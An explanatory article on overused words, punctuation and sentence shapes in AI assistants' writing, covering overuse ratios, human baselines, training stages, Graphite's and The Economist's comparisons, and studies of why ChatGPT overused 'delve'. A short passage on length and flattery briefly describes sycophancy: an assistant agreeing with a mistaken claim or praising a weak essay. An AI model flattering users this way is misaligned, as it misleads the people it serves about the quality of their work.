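# Stock writing patterns in AI assistants: their causes and how developers measure and reduce them

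## What stock writing patterns are and how an assistant is trained

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text piece by piece by predicting what comes next. A *stock pattern* is a word, punctuation habit, phrase or sentence shape that a model uses much more often than comparable human writers do. These patterns differ between model families and change from one generation to the next. For example, ChatGPT overused the verb "delve" in 2023 and early 2024, but by 2025 the word had become much rarer in its answers. Stock patterns are useful for studying the unplanned effects of training because developers mostly do not intend them, and anyone can see them and, with some care, count them.

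Here is an invented answer to a user who has asked how to start a compost heap:

> Composting isn't just a way to get rid of kitchen scraps — it's a journey that transforms your whole garden. Layer vegetable peelings with dry leaves, keep the heap as damp as a wrung-out sponge, and turn it every two weeks. This matters: without air, the heap will rot and smell. Before you delve into the finer points, start small. Your reward will be rich, vibrant, living soil, the single best gift you can give your plants.

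Roughly half of this is usable advice. The first sentence rejects a modest description to assert a grander one ("isn't just … it's"), joins the two halves with an em dash, and uses an advertising slogan ("a journey that transforms your whole garden"). "This matters" labels the next clause as important, which is already obvious because a rotten heap smells. "Delve" is the best-known stock word. The last sentence has three adjectives in a row, two of them upbeat, and a superlative. A gardening columnist might have written any of these. The habit shows only when the same patterns appear in thousands of answers, on topics as different as compost and tax law, more often than columnists use them.

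### Kinds of pattern

The patterns fall into five broad kinds, which differ mainly in how hard they are to count.

Single words are the easiest patterns for a program to detect. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, which volunteer editors keep to help one another spot undisclosed machine text in the encyclopedia, groups these words by period. It lists "delve" and "tapestry" under the GPT-4 years, and "dependable" and "quietly" under models from mid-2026 onwards. A program can still make mistakes with single words. The editors point out that "underscore" can mean "emphasize" or refer to the keyboard character, and that overuse of one word doesn't necessarily extend to its synonyms.

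Punctuation is nearly as easy. The standard example is the em dash, which models have used where people more often use commas, colons or parentheses. The editors now list it as a historical sign because many of the newest models avoid it.

Stock sentence shapes give more trouble because the words change while the shape stays the same. The most discussed family is *contrast by negation*, which rejects one thing, or treats it as incomplete, to assert another. Examples are "not X, but Y" and "not just X, but also Y". The reversed form, "Y rather than X", is especially common in recent output, according to the Wikipedia editors. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) identifies the family with a figure of classical rhetoric in which speakers go back and correct themselves. Cicero used it against Catiline: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." Because the shape is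 old and respectable, a complaint about it has to concern how often or where it is used. The other familiar shape is the group of three adjectives or short phrases, which can make a thin analysis look complete.

Signals of importance are phrases that claim something is significant, from the plain "this matters" to the more ornate "a pivotal moment" and "a testament to". In December 2024 someone added a passage to the Wikipedia article on Bacnotan, a town in the Philippines, about how Spanish rule had changed the spelling of its name. According to the passage, the spelling also reflected "the enduring legacy of the community's resistance".

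Advertising-style phrasing includes superlatives, slogans and upbeat adjectives such as "vibrant" or "renowned". For example, a town may be described as "nestled" somewhere or said to "boast" a market. The editors report that older models such as GPT-4 were more blatantly positive, and that newer ones praise more subtly.

These kinds overlap ("vibrant" is both a single word and an advertising adjective), and there are others. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) is about the names models give characters in stories, and also mentions formulaic openings such as "In a world where". The paper's measure applies to anything a program can pick out of a finished text and count. Some researchers call such overused items *slop*, a word also used for low-quality machine text in general.

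### Why a list is not a measurement

The Wikipedia page is probably the most detailed list compiled by readers rather than programs. Its editors describe it as "observations, not rules". Observations are enough for their purpose, because an editor who finds a dozen of the listed words in one new paragraph has good reason to check its sources more closely.

But the examples come from text that editors already took to be machine-written. They show that a pattern occurs in such text, but not how often it occurs there or in articles that people wrote. Readers also notice what is present more easily than what is missing, and they look for a pattern once it is famous. The list probably reflects ChatGPT's writing more than other chatbots', because Wikipedia contributors have historically used ChatGPT the most. The entries are also unevenly sourced. Many of those on vocabulary cite published word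 counts, while the claim that the newest models use more commas and full stops than people do still has a "citation needed" tag.

Sources disagree about whether superlatives are a sign of AI writing. The editors list superlatives such as "one of the best" among the signs of human writing. Druck (2026) compared human and machine articles on the same topics in *AI Tells*, a study from the marketing company Graphite, and found that Claude Opus 5 favours superlative phrases such as "single most". Both could be right about their own texts, since encyclopedia entries and web articles are different kinds of writing, but confirming this would require counting superlatives in each.

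### The overuse ratio

The count has to cover two bodies of text. The *overuse ratio* is a pattern's rate in model text divided by its rate in the *human baseline*, which is human text of the same genre, preferably from before ChatGPT:

$$\text{overuse ratio} = \frac{\text{rate in model text}}{\text{rate in human baseline}}$$

*Antislop* (2025), a paper on finding and removing such patterns, applies the same formula to words and to phrases of two or three words.

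Suppose a researcher collects 300,000 words of travel articles written by a model and 600,000 words written by people. The word "vibrant" appears 45 times in the first collection and 12 times in the second. That is 150 times per million words for the model and 20 per million for the people, so the overuse ratio is 150 / 20 = 7.5. Dividing the raw counts would have given 3.75, half the correct ratio, because the human collection is twice as large.

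A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the pattern at the human rate, and a ratio below 1 means that it uses the pattern less often than people do. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka describes how ChatGPT removes the phrase "in order to" from drafts that people ask it to review. Readers rarely complain that a phrase is missing, so a list tends to leave out underused phrases that a ratio would reveal.

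The ratio is unstable when the human count is small. If "vibrant" had appeared only once in the human articles, the ratio would have been 90. A second appearance would have cut it to 45, and with none there would be no ratio. The largest ratios therefore deserve some suspicion. *Antislop* reports patterns that Google's gemma-3-12b uses up to 85,000 times as often as people, which is only possible for patterns that hardly occur in the human text. A common word with a ratio of 5 may affect far more sentences.

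Human writers also differ from one another, so a gap between model and human text means little until one knows how large the ordinary gaps are. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides the average difference between model and human passages by the standard error of the differences between two consecutive passages of human text. Boggia instead shuffles the labels "human" and "model" at random many times and checks how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. For contrast by negation, the models in Boggia's study had a ratio of about 2.2 in both academic abstracts and speeches. Shuffling produced a gap that large 28% of the time for abstracts and 3% of the time for speeches. Boggia adds that even the result for speeches would not survive a strict correction for testing seven genres at once.

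### How the baseline changes the answer

The genre of the baseline can greatly change the ratio. In the same study, Boggia found 1.2 cases of contrast by negation per 10,000 words in human-written encyclopedia articles and 17.2 in human argumentative essays, which often reject one claim in favour of another. Argumentative essays from three Claude models had 22.0, which is close to the rate in human essays (a ratio of 1.3) but about 18 times the rate in encyclopedia articles.

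Boggia's human baseline matches in genre, but its essays come from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, a Victorian book, so some of any difference may be due to period. *Antislop* uses only creative writing for its model texts and compares their phrases with human fiction, but it compares single words with a table of word frequencies in general text. A word that is common in all fiction could therefore get a high ratio even if the model uses it no more often than human fiction writers do.

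Two designs avoid much of this. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a study in which Alex Reinhart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected 12,000 human texts from various genres, gave models the first 500 words of each, and asked for the next 500. Every continuation therefore has a human counterpart on the same subject and in the same genre. Druck has models write on the topics of existing human articles.

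Human text written after ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022 may contain machine writing or human imitation of it. The Wikipedia editors cite a study that detected the influence of language models in spoken podcasts by 2024. Either effect raises the human rate and makes a model's overuse look smaller than it is.

### The stages of training

A high ratio shows that a habit exists. Finding its source requires knowing the stages by which developers turn an untrained network into an assistant. The phrase "a testament to", for example, could become more common at any of these stages.

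Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which they start from random parameters and train the network to predict what comes next in very large collections of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls the result a *base model* and describes it as generally not yet suited to practical applications. A base model continues a text but has not been trained to answer requests. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) observes that it also reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately. If that data included many press releases and travel brochures, the base model would already use "a testament to" often.

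All later training is *post-training*, and it usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, lists response style among the things this stage teaches. According to an earlier book with the same title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard recipe in ChatGPT's early days used about 10,000 examples, most of them written by humans. If the people who wrote the examples liked the phrase, or if an older model wrote the examples, the new model would pick it up by imitation.

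Next, developers collect *preference data*, which consists of two or more answers to the same prompt and a person's or a model's judgement of which is better. Raters who read quickly might choose the answer that sounds more polished, and a stock phrase that adds polish would then appear more often in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones.

Developers use these judgements to train a *reward model*, a separate network that gives any answer a score meant to predict what raters would prefer. It learns from whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones, so it could reward the phrase itself, even in an answer that no rater would have liked.

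*Preference optimisation* then trains the assistant to produce the answers that raters prefer. Developers can do this through the reward model, or they can use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the assistant on the preference pairs without a reward model. Because the target is the winning answer, a slight preference among raters for the phrase, say 55 to 45, could put it into most of the assistant's answers.

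*Reinforcement learning* is the more general procedure in which a model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When a reward model provides the scores, reinforcement learning is one way to carry out preference optimisation. The scores can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, or from an *LLM judge*, a language model that rates text. Training can make a phrase more common because it happens to appear in high-scoring answers, even if the scoring ignores style.

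Real training recipes vary in length and order. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), reinforcement learning comes before DPO, and a further stage of "charter alignment" follows. The Instella developers also released a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, from every stage. A researcher can compute the overuse ratio of "a testament to" at each checkpoint and see where it jumps. A jump after DPO would be evidence that DPO raised the rate, but it would not show whether DPO created the habit or multiplied a small existing one. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish checkpoints from each stage, so outsiders do most of this work on open models.

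### Length, flattery and authorship

People who complain about machine prose often combine several complaints, including one about length. In the larger Apertus model, reinforcement learning cut the average answer from 367 to 253 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and DPO then raised it to 495. If a model nearly doubles the length of its answers but uses em dashes at the same rate per thousand words, each answer will contain nearly twice as many. This is why the overuse ratio uses rates. A short answer can also be full of stock patterns, such as a twenty-word answer that consists entirely of slogans.

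Flattery of the user, which researchers call sycophancy, is a fault of judgement. An assistant can agree with a mistaken claim or praise a weak essay in plain words. "Great question!" is a stock phrase that can also be sycophantic. Anyone can count how often it appears, but deciding whether it is flattery requires reading the user's question.

An overuse ratio describes a model's output in bulk, so it doesn't show who wrote a particular text. Pew Research Center ran a detection program on a random sample of 10,000 web pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. Suppose that 10% is the true share, and that some sentence shape appears on 60% of AI-written pages and 10% of human-written ones, six times as often. Among 1,000 pages, the shape would appear on 60 of the 100 AI-written ones and 90 of the 900 human-written ones. Someone who treated it as proof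 of AI authorship would be wrong about 90 of the 150 pages that contain it.

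## A count of stock patterns in 100,000 matched articles

In September 2026 the marketing agency Graphite published overuse ratios for thousands of words and phrases. Its chief AI officer, Druck, and two colleagues compared 10,000 articles by people with 10,000 on the same topics from each of nine language models. They found nearly 13,000 stock patterns, which they call "tells". Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 six days after publication, and the team added it as a tenth model in an update on 1 October.

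### How the comparison works

All the human articles date from before ChatGPT. The journalist Сизов reports in *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»* (2026) that the models rewrote these articles from abstracts. All the models received one fixed prompt. Franzen reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026) that it did not ask them to imitate human authors or avoid known patterns. The ratios therefore describe how the models write when nobody asks for a particular style.

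A program then searched the articles for single words, phrases of two or three words, and "frames". A frame is a word pattern with a gap of up to three words, which Graphite writes as an underscore. For example, "is more than a _ it" matches both "a kitchen is more than a room; it is" and "the festival is more than a local tradition; it is". Frames let a program count some sentence patterns whose wording varies, as long as a few words stay the same.

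An item counts as a stock pattern if its overuse ratio is at least 2 and it is reasonably common. In Graphite's interactive comparison, a word or phrase must appear in at least 250 articles in one of the collections, and a frame in at least 120. The comparison leaves out items that never occur in the human articles.

These minimums exclude phrases that are rare everywhere, but a phrase can meet them with only two or three uses in the human articles. A ratio around 100 is therefore good evidence that a model overuses a phrase, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

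Graphite also used two measures that don't depend on a list of patterns. *Word-distribution divergence* compares each word's share of all the words in a model's articles with its share in the human articles, then adds up the differences across the vocabulary. Lower scores mean more similar word use. The measure counts single words regardless of order, so a model could write "this matters" a hundred times as often as people do and barely change the score, because "this" and "matters" are both common words.

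The other measure is a score for *mannered prose*, Anthropic's name for metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. A program can't easily count this, so Graphite had an LLM judge, Claude Opus 5, give a score from 0 to 100 to each article on 1,000 of the topics.

### Slogans, signals of importance and contrasts

Druck groups some of Opus 5.5's patterns by theme in the October update, with these overuse ratios:

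| Kind of pattern | Examples and overuse ratios |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluative adjectives | "dependable" 23, "steady" 11, "thoughtful" 9, "meaningful" 8 |
| Signals of importance | "this matters" 116, "why _ matters" 92, "matters most" 12 |
| Transitions | "looking ahead the" 40, "adds another layer" 27, "what comes next" 24, "in practice" 7 |
| Contrast by negation | "is more than a _ it" 98, "rather than simply" 32, "not only about" 13, "instead it" 8 |

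The adjectives are milder than the "vibrant" and "renowned" of older models, but like advertising copy, they rate a thing without describing it. Opus 5.5 also uses more phrases about helpfulness than Opus 5 did. "Can help you" is eight times as common, and "is especially helpful" is 12 times as common. For example, the invented sentence "A dependable pair of boots can help you enjoy every walk" contains two of these patterns but no facts about the boots.

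Most of the other entries would go unnoticed in a single article. A careful writer might well use "in practice" once. It is a stock pattern by Graphite's definition because it appears at seven times the human rate, although few readers would complain about it. The program finds patterns that nobody has yet learned to look for, which is its main advantage over a list that readers compile.

### How the model families differ

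About 65% of the patterns are specific to one model family. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, tends to correct and qualify statements. Graphite combined phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" into a measure of "corrective framing", and Astra uses them 12 times as often as the human writers. *‘This Matters’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that one of Astra's common qualifications, "does not establish", appears 275 times as often in its articles as in Claude's.

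By contrast, Claude uses more superlatives. For example, "the most powerful" is 24 times as common in Opus 5.5's articles as in Astra's, whereas the cautious "not necessarily" is 17 times as common in Astra's. Claude Opus 5 also used "less like a _ and more like" about 105 times as often as people, and "less X, more Y" comparisons in general 82 times as often. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tends to use formal transitions such as "furthermore", and it uses intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" 13 times as often as people.

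The 65% figure partly reflects the cutoff. If Claude used a phrase at 2.1 times the human rate and GPT used it at 1.9 times, Graphite would credit it to Claude alone. But there is separate evidence that the families write differently. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, describes a classifier built to decide whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek. It was right 97% of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles*. Guessing would give 20%. The classifier picked up regularities in word choice that the researchers mostly missed. When they tried the task themselves with only two models, they were right 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

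By late 2026, identifying the source of a text no longer required a specially trained classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon identified text from the three biggest labs almost perfectly. Naming the exact model was harder, and success depended on how long that model had been public. The models also attributed text from some new open-weight models (which anyone can download) to Anthropic or OpenAI. According to the paper, this is consistent with reports of *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. If so, patterns can spread from one model family to another, and the families may become harder to tell apart.

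### Old patterns fade and new ones replace them

The differences between versions of the same model are nearly as large. Druck found around 3,700 patterns in Astra's articles, slightly more than in those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models share only 45% of the patterns found in either. If Sol had about 3,600, they share roughly 2,300, while about 1,400 of Astra's are new and a similar number of Sol's are gone. Some of this turnover comes from the cutoff, since a phrase that rises from 1.9 to 2.1 times the human rate counts as new. Other changes are far too large for the cutoff to explain. Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

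Claude changed in a similar way between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The older model used the emphatic "is genuinely" 26 times as often as the newer one, which uses the helpful phrases described above instead. Сизов notes that Opus 5.5 avoids "it's not X, it's Y" but still tends to write that something is "more than X". Both patterns move from a modest description to a grander one, but a reader looking for the word "not" would miss the second.

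The best-known patterns have declined most clearly. Graphite tracks 11 of them separately, including "delve", "landscape" and formulaic endings. Their average strength fell by 21% to 50% across the three model families, and Astra now uses well-known patterns 29% less often than the human writers.

Use of the em dash changed the most. Astra uses it 95% less often than GPT-5 and 88% less often than people, which implies that GPT-5 used it at two to three times the human rate. Claude Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words, which is close to the human rate. According to Franzen, Opus 5.5 uses 0.015 per 1,000 words, or about one in 67,000 words. People now use the em dash more often than Astra or Opus 5.5, although readers take it as a sign of machine writing.

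Graphite concludes that patterns change but "do not go away". That is fair for the latest model change, in which the number of Claude's patterns fell by only 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548. The drop is larger over a longer period. Franzen gives 3,746 patterns for Opus 4 and 3,059 for Opus 4.6, so Opus 5.5, with 2,548, has about a third fewer than Opus 4. Over the same period, the combined strength of the 11 famous patterns fell by 53%. One figure counts patterns and the other measures their strength, but together they suggest that Claude's developers have reduced the famous patterns faster than the rest.

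Druck suspects that this is deliberate. He told Franzen that developers probably test for particular patterns and try to remove them. The study compares finished articles and has no evidence about training, so it can't confirm his guess.

Removing a famous pattern also doesn't guarantee more natural prose. 爱范儿's Chinese news report *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026) describes a test in which the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis put the same 900 English questions to different models. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.4 em dashes per answer, while Fable 5.2 used about one em dash per twenty answers. Yet Artificial Analysis estimated that Fable 5.2 would win only 25% of comparisons with Fable 5.1 for natural expression. Fable 5.2's answers were also 43% shorter and less dense with information, so the missing dashes may not have affected the result.

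### Closeness to human word use

The two general measures put the models in different orders:

| Model | Word-distribution divergence | Mannered-prose score | Stock patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.064 | 16.75 | 2,666 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.052 | 10.57 | 2,548 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.109 | 7.91 | about 3,700 |

Claude's word use is closer than GPT's to that of the human articles, and it is getting closer. Opus 5.5's divergence is 19% lower than Opus 5's, which was lower than Opus 4's. GPT's word use is moving further from the human articles. Astra's divergence is 8% higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.101, and also higher than that of the much older GPT-4.1.

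The order reverses for mannered prose. The human articles scored 6.65. Astra scored about 1.2 times as high, Opus 5.5 about 1.6 times, and Opus 5 2.5 times, which was 19% higher than Opus 4. On this evidence, a company that wanted plain articles could reasonably choose Astra, even though its vocabulary is the least human of the three.

A model can become more human overall, as measured by divergence, and still keep thousands of stock patterns. Most of the words in any article are common ones such as "the", "of" and "people", so divergence falls if Opus 5.5 uses these in more nearly human proportions. A phrase such as "looking ahead the" accounts for so few of the words that divergence can fall even if the model still uses it at 40 times the human rate.

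These results do not measure quality. Franzen points out that a lower divergence does not show that readers would mistake an article for human work, or that the article is more accurate or useful. Druck says that the study does not evaluate whether similarity to human writing is good.

### How much the results depend on the design

Dellinger advises readers to take the study "with a grain of salt" because Graphite is a marketing company. Graphite sells search-engine optimisation and gains publicity from striking numbers about AI writing, so it has a reason to want a large count. It has no obvious reason to favour one lab's model over another's. It has published the articles and pattern data for anyone to download, so its counts are easier to check than those of most companies.

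The total of 13,000 is less informative than the comparisons between models. "This matters", "why _ matters" and "matters most" are separate entries but probably come from one habit, and "rather than simply" overlaps with "rather than". Two groups of human writers would probably also differ by a factor of two on many phrases, so the count of 2,548 for Opus 5.5 doesn't by itself show how far its writing is from people's. Comparing it with the count for Opus 5 is more useful, because both counts used the same rules and human articles.

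Genre is a larger problem, since every text in the study is a web article. IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026) reports a separate count by Arena, a site that compares chatbots, using chat answers from August and September 2026. In those answers, Opus 5 used 15.2 em dashes per 1,000 words and Opus 5.5 used 0.8, a fall of 95%. This is close to the 99% fall Graphite found, but both models used em dashes more often in chat than in Graphite's articles, about five times as often for Opus 5 and about fifty times for Opus 5.5. Graphite's finding that Opus 5 used em dashes at the human rate therefore describes its web articles, and a user who met Opus 5 only in chat would have had good reason to find them excessive.

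The overuse ratio depends on which human texts are the baseline, even within web writing. Pew Research Center counted em dashes in a sample of 490,000 English-language texts from the web and found about 0.58 per 1,000 words in early 2023. Graphite's human articles must have close to 3 per 1,000, since Opus 5 roughly matched them at 2.92. The same model would have had an overuse ratio of about 5 against Pew's sample. Graphite's baseline is the better match for the articles it asked the models to write, because Pew's sample includes many kinds of pages that aren't articles. But "the human rate" in Graphite's results means the rate in the articles it selected.

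Pew's figures also show why Graphite was right to use old articles. By early 2026 the em dash rate on the web had nearly doubled, to 11.19 per 10,000 words, and the rate of "negative parallelism", Pew's term for contrast by negation, had risen from 0.87 to 2.36. A model that used negative parallelism at 12 times the early 2023 rate would, without changing, be at only about 4.4 times the early 2026 rate. Machine-written pages probably account for much of the increase, though people may be writing differently too. Druck told Franzen about a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had typed the em dash on a slide.

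The judge for the mannered-prose score, Claude Opus 5, might be lenient towards prose like its own. It still rated its own articles as much more mannered than the human ones, so any leniency did not hide that difference, but it could distort the comparison with Astra. Ratios between scores also mean less than ratios between counts, such as counts of em dashes, because a score of 16 on a model's scale from 0 to 100 need not represent twice as much mannered prose as a score of 8.

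Finally, the count measures each model's patterns under a single prompt. A user who asks for a blunt memo or supplies a sample of their own writing might get quite different ones.

### The Economist's comparison with its own articles

The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026), published in late July, used a similar design with a different baseline. The newspaper asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to write versions of its own articles from short summaries, without searching the web. The comparison covered 1.2 million words in 55,940 sentences. To avoid mistaking its house style for human writing in general, the newspaper also compared the machine versions with journalism from CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and with extracts from novels published between 1950 and 2022.

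Several results agree with Graphite's. The models no longer use "delve", ChatGPT uses fewer em dashes than any human group in the study, and ChatGPT and Claude use more constructions such as "not X but Y" than people do. The Economist found that Claude still used more em dashes than human writers. Less than two months later, Opus 5.5 had almost stopped using them.

Other results concern features that Graphite's phrase lists would not detect. The models use long, Latinate words such as "significant" and "consequences" more than people do, and they turn verbs into nouns, writing "expansion" where a person might write "expand". Their most overused word is "and", because their sentences are long. They use fewer commas and semicolons than people do, and hardly any parentheses. The finding on commas contradicts the unsourced claim on Wikipedia's advice page that the newest models use more commas.

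Some of these differences may come from the study's design. The Economist says that the models use less punctuation partly because they don't quote experts. A journalist can interview an economist, but a model with a short summary and no web access would have to invent a source to quote. The long sentences may also be due to the genre, since Opus 5.5 averaged only 10 words per sentence in Arena's chat answers, down from 12 for Opus 5.

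The AI-written summaries are another possible influence. A model given "significant consequences" in its prompt is likely to repeat the phrase. Graphite's study may have the same problem. In an earlier study, Graphite had GPT-5 write a 100-word summary of each human article, then gave the summaries to other models to write from. If it did this again, all the models could have picked up some of GPT-5's vocabulary. This can't explain most of the patterns, though, because shared summaries would make the model families more alike, and 65% of the patterns belong to only one family.

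The Economist concludes that AI writing becomes more similar to human prose "with every update". Graphite's divergence scores support this for Claude but contradict it for GPT. The newest GPT model has dropped the em dash and "delve", but its general vocabulary has moved further from that of human writers.

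## "Delve": the search for the training stage that inflates a word

In 2020, before ChatGPT, "delves" appeared about 0.2 times per million words in the abstracts on PubMed, a database of biomedical research. By early 2024 the rate was 14 per million, as Juzek and Ward (2024) report in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*.

When Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 abstracts, it used "delves" 183 times per million words. GPT-4o-mini, a later model, used it 23 times per million when writing from the same notes, while "underscore" rose from 18 per million to 1,365. OpenAI may have intervened, or raters may have tired of "delve", but Juzek and Ward could not rule out an artefact of their method. By mid-2026 The Economist found that the models no longer used "delve".

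### Counting excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) found in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* that "delves" was one of hundreds of words that suddenly became more common in PubMed abstracts. Epidemiologists estimate how many people an epidemic has killed by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. The researchers adapted this method to word frequencies in 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024.

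For each word they found the share of 2024 abstracts that contained it, $p$. They then extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to get the share they would have expected without ChatGPT, $q$. Two numbers describe the excess:

$$\delta = p - q \qquad r = \frac{p}{q}$$

The ratio $r$ picks out rare words and the gap $\delta$ picks out common ones. "Delves" had a ratio of 28. "Potential" had a gap of 0.052, so the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than the trend predicted.

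The ratio of 28 doesn't measure how much a model overuses the word, because the 2024 abstracts mix human and machine writing. ChatGPT-3.5's own rate of 183 per million is about 570 times the rate in Juzek and Ward's PubMed data.

Sudden jumps in vocabulary had happened before. "Zika" had a ratio of 40 in 2017, and the COVID pandemic produced 190 excess words in 2021. But almost all of those words described the subject of the research. Nearly all of the 454 excess words in 2024 were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs.

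Each gap also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that a model wrote or edited. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, then a model wrote or edited at least 5.2% of abstracts. Kobak and colleagues raised this minimum by counting abstracts that contained any word from a set. A set of 291 rare words gave 13.6% and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4%, so they put the minimum at 13.5%.

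The true share was probably much higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) explain why in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, using the word "these". They expected it in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 and found it in 50%, a gap of 17 points. But about a third of the abstracts that went through a model would have contained "these" anyway, and those add nothing to the gap. Dividing by the share of abstracts expected to lack the word corrects for this:

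$$\frac{0.50 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.25$$

With larger sets of words, the corrected method gives 31% for 2024 abstracts. By December 2025, 89% of full papers showed signs of a model's help. Both figures cover only open-access papers, so the sample differs from the earlier one.

Neither method can distinguish a model's "delves" from that of a scientist who has picked up the habit. Both also miss authors who use a model but delete the word. Kobak and colleagues found a gap of about 5% for the United Kingdom and 20% for China, and they note that native speakers may simply be better at spotting and removing unnatural words.

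### Testing explanations by elimination

None of this explains why ChatGPT favoured the word. Juzek and Ward identified 21 words, including "delves" and "underscore", that had spiked in PubMed without an obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used significantly more than human authors did. They then considered possible causes.

One possible explanation is that "delves" is common in ChatGPT's training data. OpenAI doesn't publish this data, so Juzek and Ward checked four plausible sources: PubMed, scientific preprints, Wikipedia, and a collection of mostly news and transcripts. "Delves" appeared at most 3.2 times per million words in any of them. This makes the explanation unlikely, though none of the four contains much marketing copy, where the word might be more common.

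Another possible cause is the design of the network. Here they used two versions of Meta's Llama 2 with the same design: the base model and the chat model, which has also gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They measured how predictable a text was for each model with per-word entropy, which is lower for more predictable text:

| | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
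| --- | --- | --- |
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The two kinds of abstract were about equally predictable for the base model, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable for the chat model. Since the two models have the same design, post-training probably caused the difference. But entropy depends on the whole text, so the 21 words may have contributed little. The effect was also weaker in the chat version of Llama 3, which scored 1.174 for human abstracts and 1.165 for ChatGPT's.

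To test human feedback directly, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts for the same paper. ChatGPT had written both abstracts, one with at least three of the 21 words and the other with none. After exclusions, 607 ratings remained. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17).

The result depended on "delve". In half of the pairs, one abstract had the word in its first sentence, and about 58% of choices went to the other abstract. In the remaining pairs, about 52% of choices went to the abstract with stock words, which is well within chance.

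Raters with these tastes would have trained "delve" out of ChatGPT. But by 2024 the word was notorious, and Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants recognised it. The comparison was also biased against the stock words, because ChatGPT had to use verbs such as "surpasses" even when they didn't fit the study, which made those abstracts worse.

### A larger experiment without "delve"

Juzek and Ward (2025) tried to fix both problems in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first looked for words that post-training makes more common. They gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and had each version continue them. The tuned model used "underscore" 125 times per million words and the base model 4.3 times, a ratio of 29. "Nuanced" had a ratio above 80, but the base model had used it only once or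 twice.

The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors had in the real second halves. So for this model, most of the words that stand out against human writing became more common somewhere in post-training.

Juzek and Ward attribute the increase mainly to DPO, the preference stage in Llama 3's training. They argue that no other difference between the two versions is known to make a model overuse words. That is a weak reason to rule out supervised fine-tuning, which can also pass on stock words.

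Their new experiment used more natural texts. Llama wrote 500 versions of an abstract for each of 50 papers, and Juzek and Ward threw out every version that contained "delve" or any of the other 20 words. From the rest they chose 30 pairs of similar length that differed as much as possible in their number of inflated words. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters there. Nearly half the data was unusable, mostly because 158 people failed the attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more of the inflated words 52.4% of the time.

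Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but that test treats every rating as independent, although each pair received about 135 ratings. Their regression allows for differences between pairs and between participants, but its reported p-value tests whether the preference differs from 0%, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the lead of 2.4 points is 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight.

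The experiment gives only modest evidence that people prefer the version with more inflated words, and none about "delve". If the 52.4% preference is real, it could still matter, because preference optimisation can turn a slight preference into frequent use. The word "nuanced" seems to have made people less likely to choose the version with more inflated words. That version received only 46.6% of choices in pairs where it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs.

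### Whether the raters' English is the source

In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that "delve" came from the regional English of the people who train the models. Companies outsource much of this work to Africa, and if "delve" is ordinary business English in Nigeria, raters there might choose answers that contain it. Juzek and Ward point out that complaints about the word have come mainly from the Global North.

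The idea fits what is known about where raters live, and also the slight preference in the second experiment, if that preference is real. But the experiment had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether readers in London would have chosen differently from readers in Lagos.

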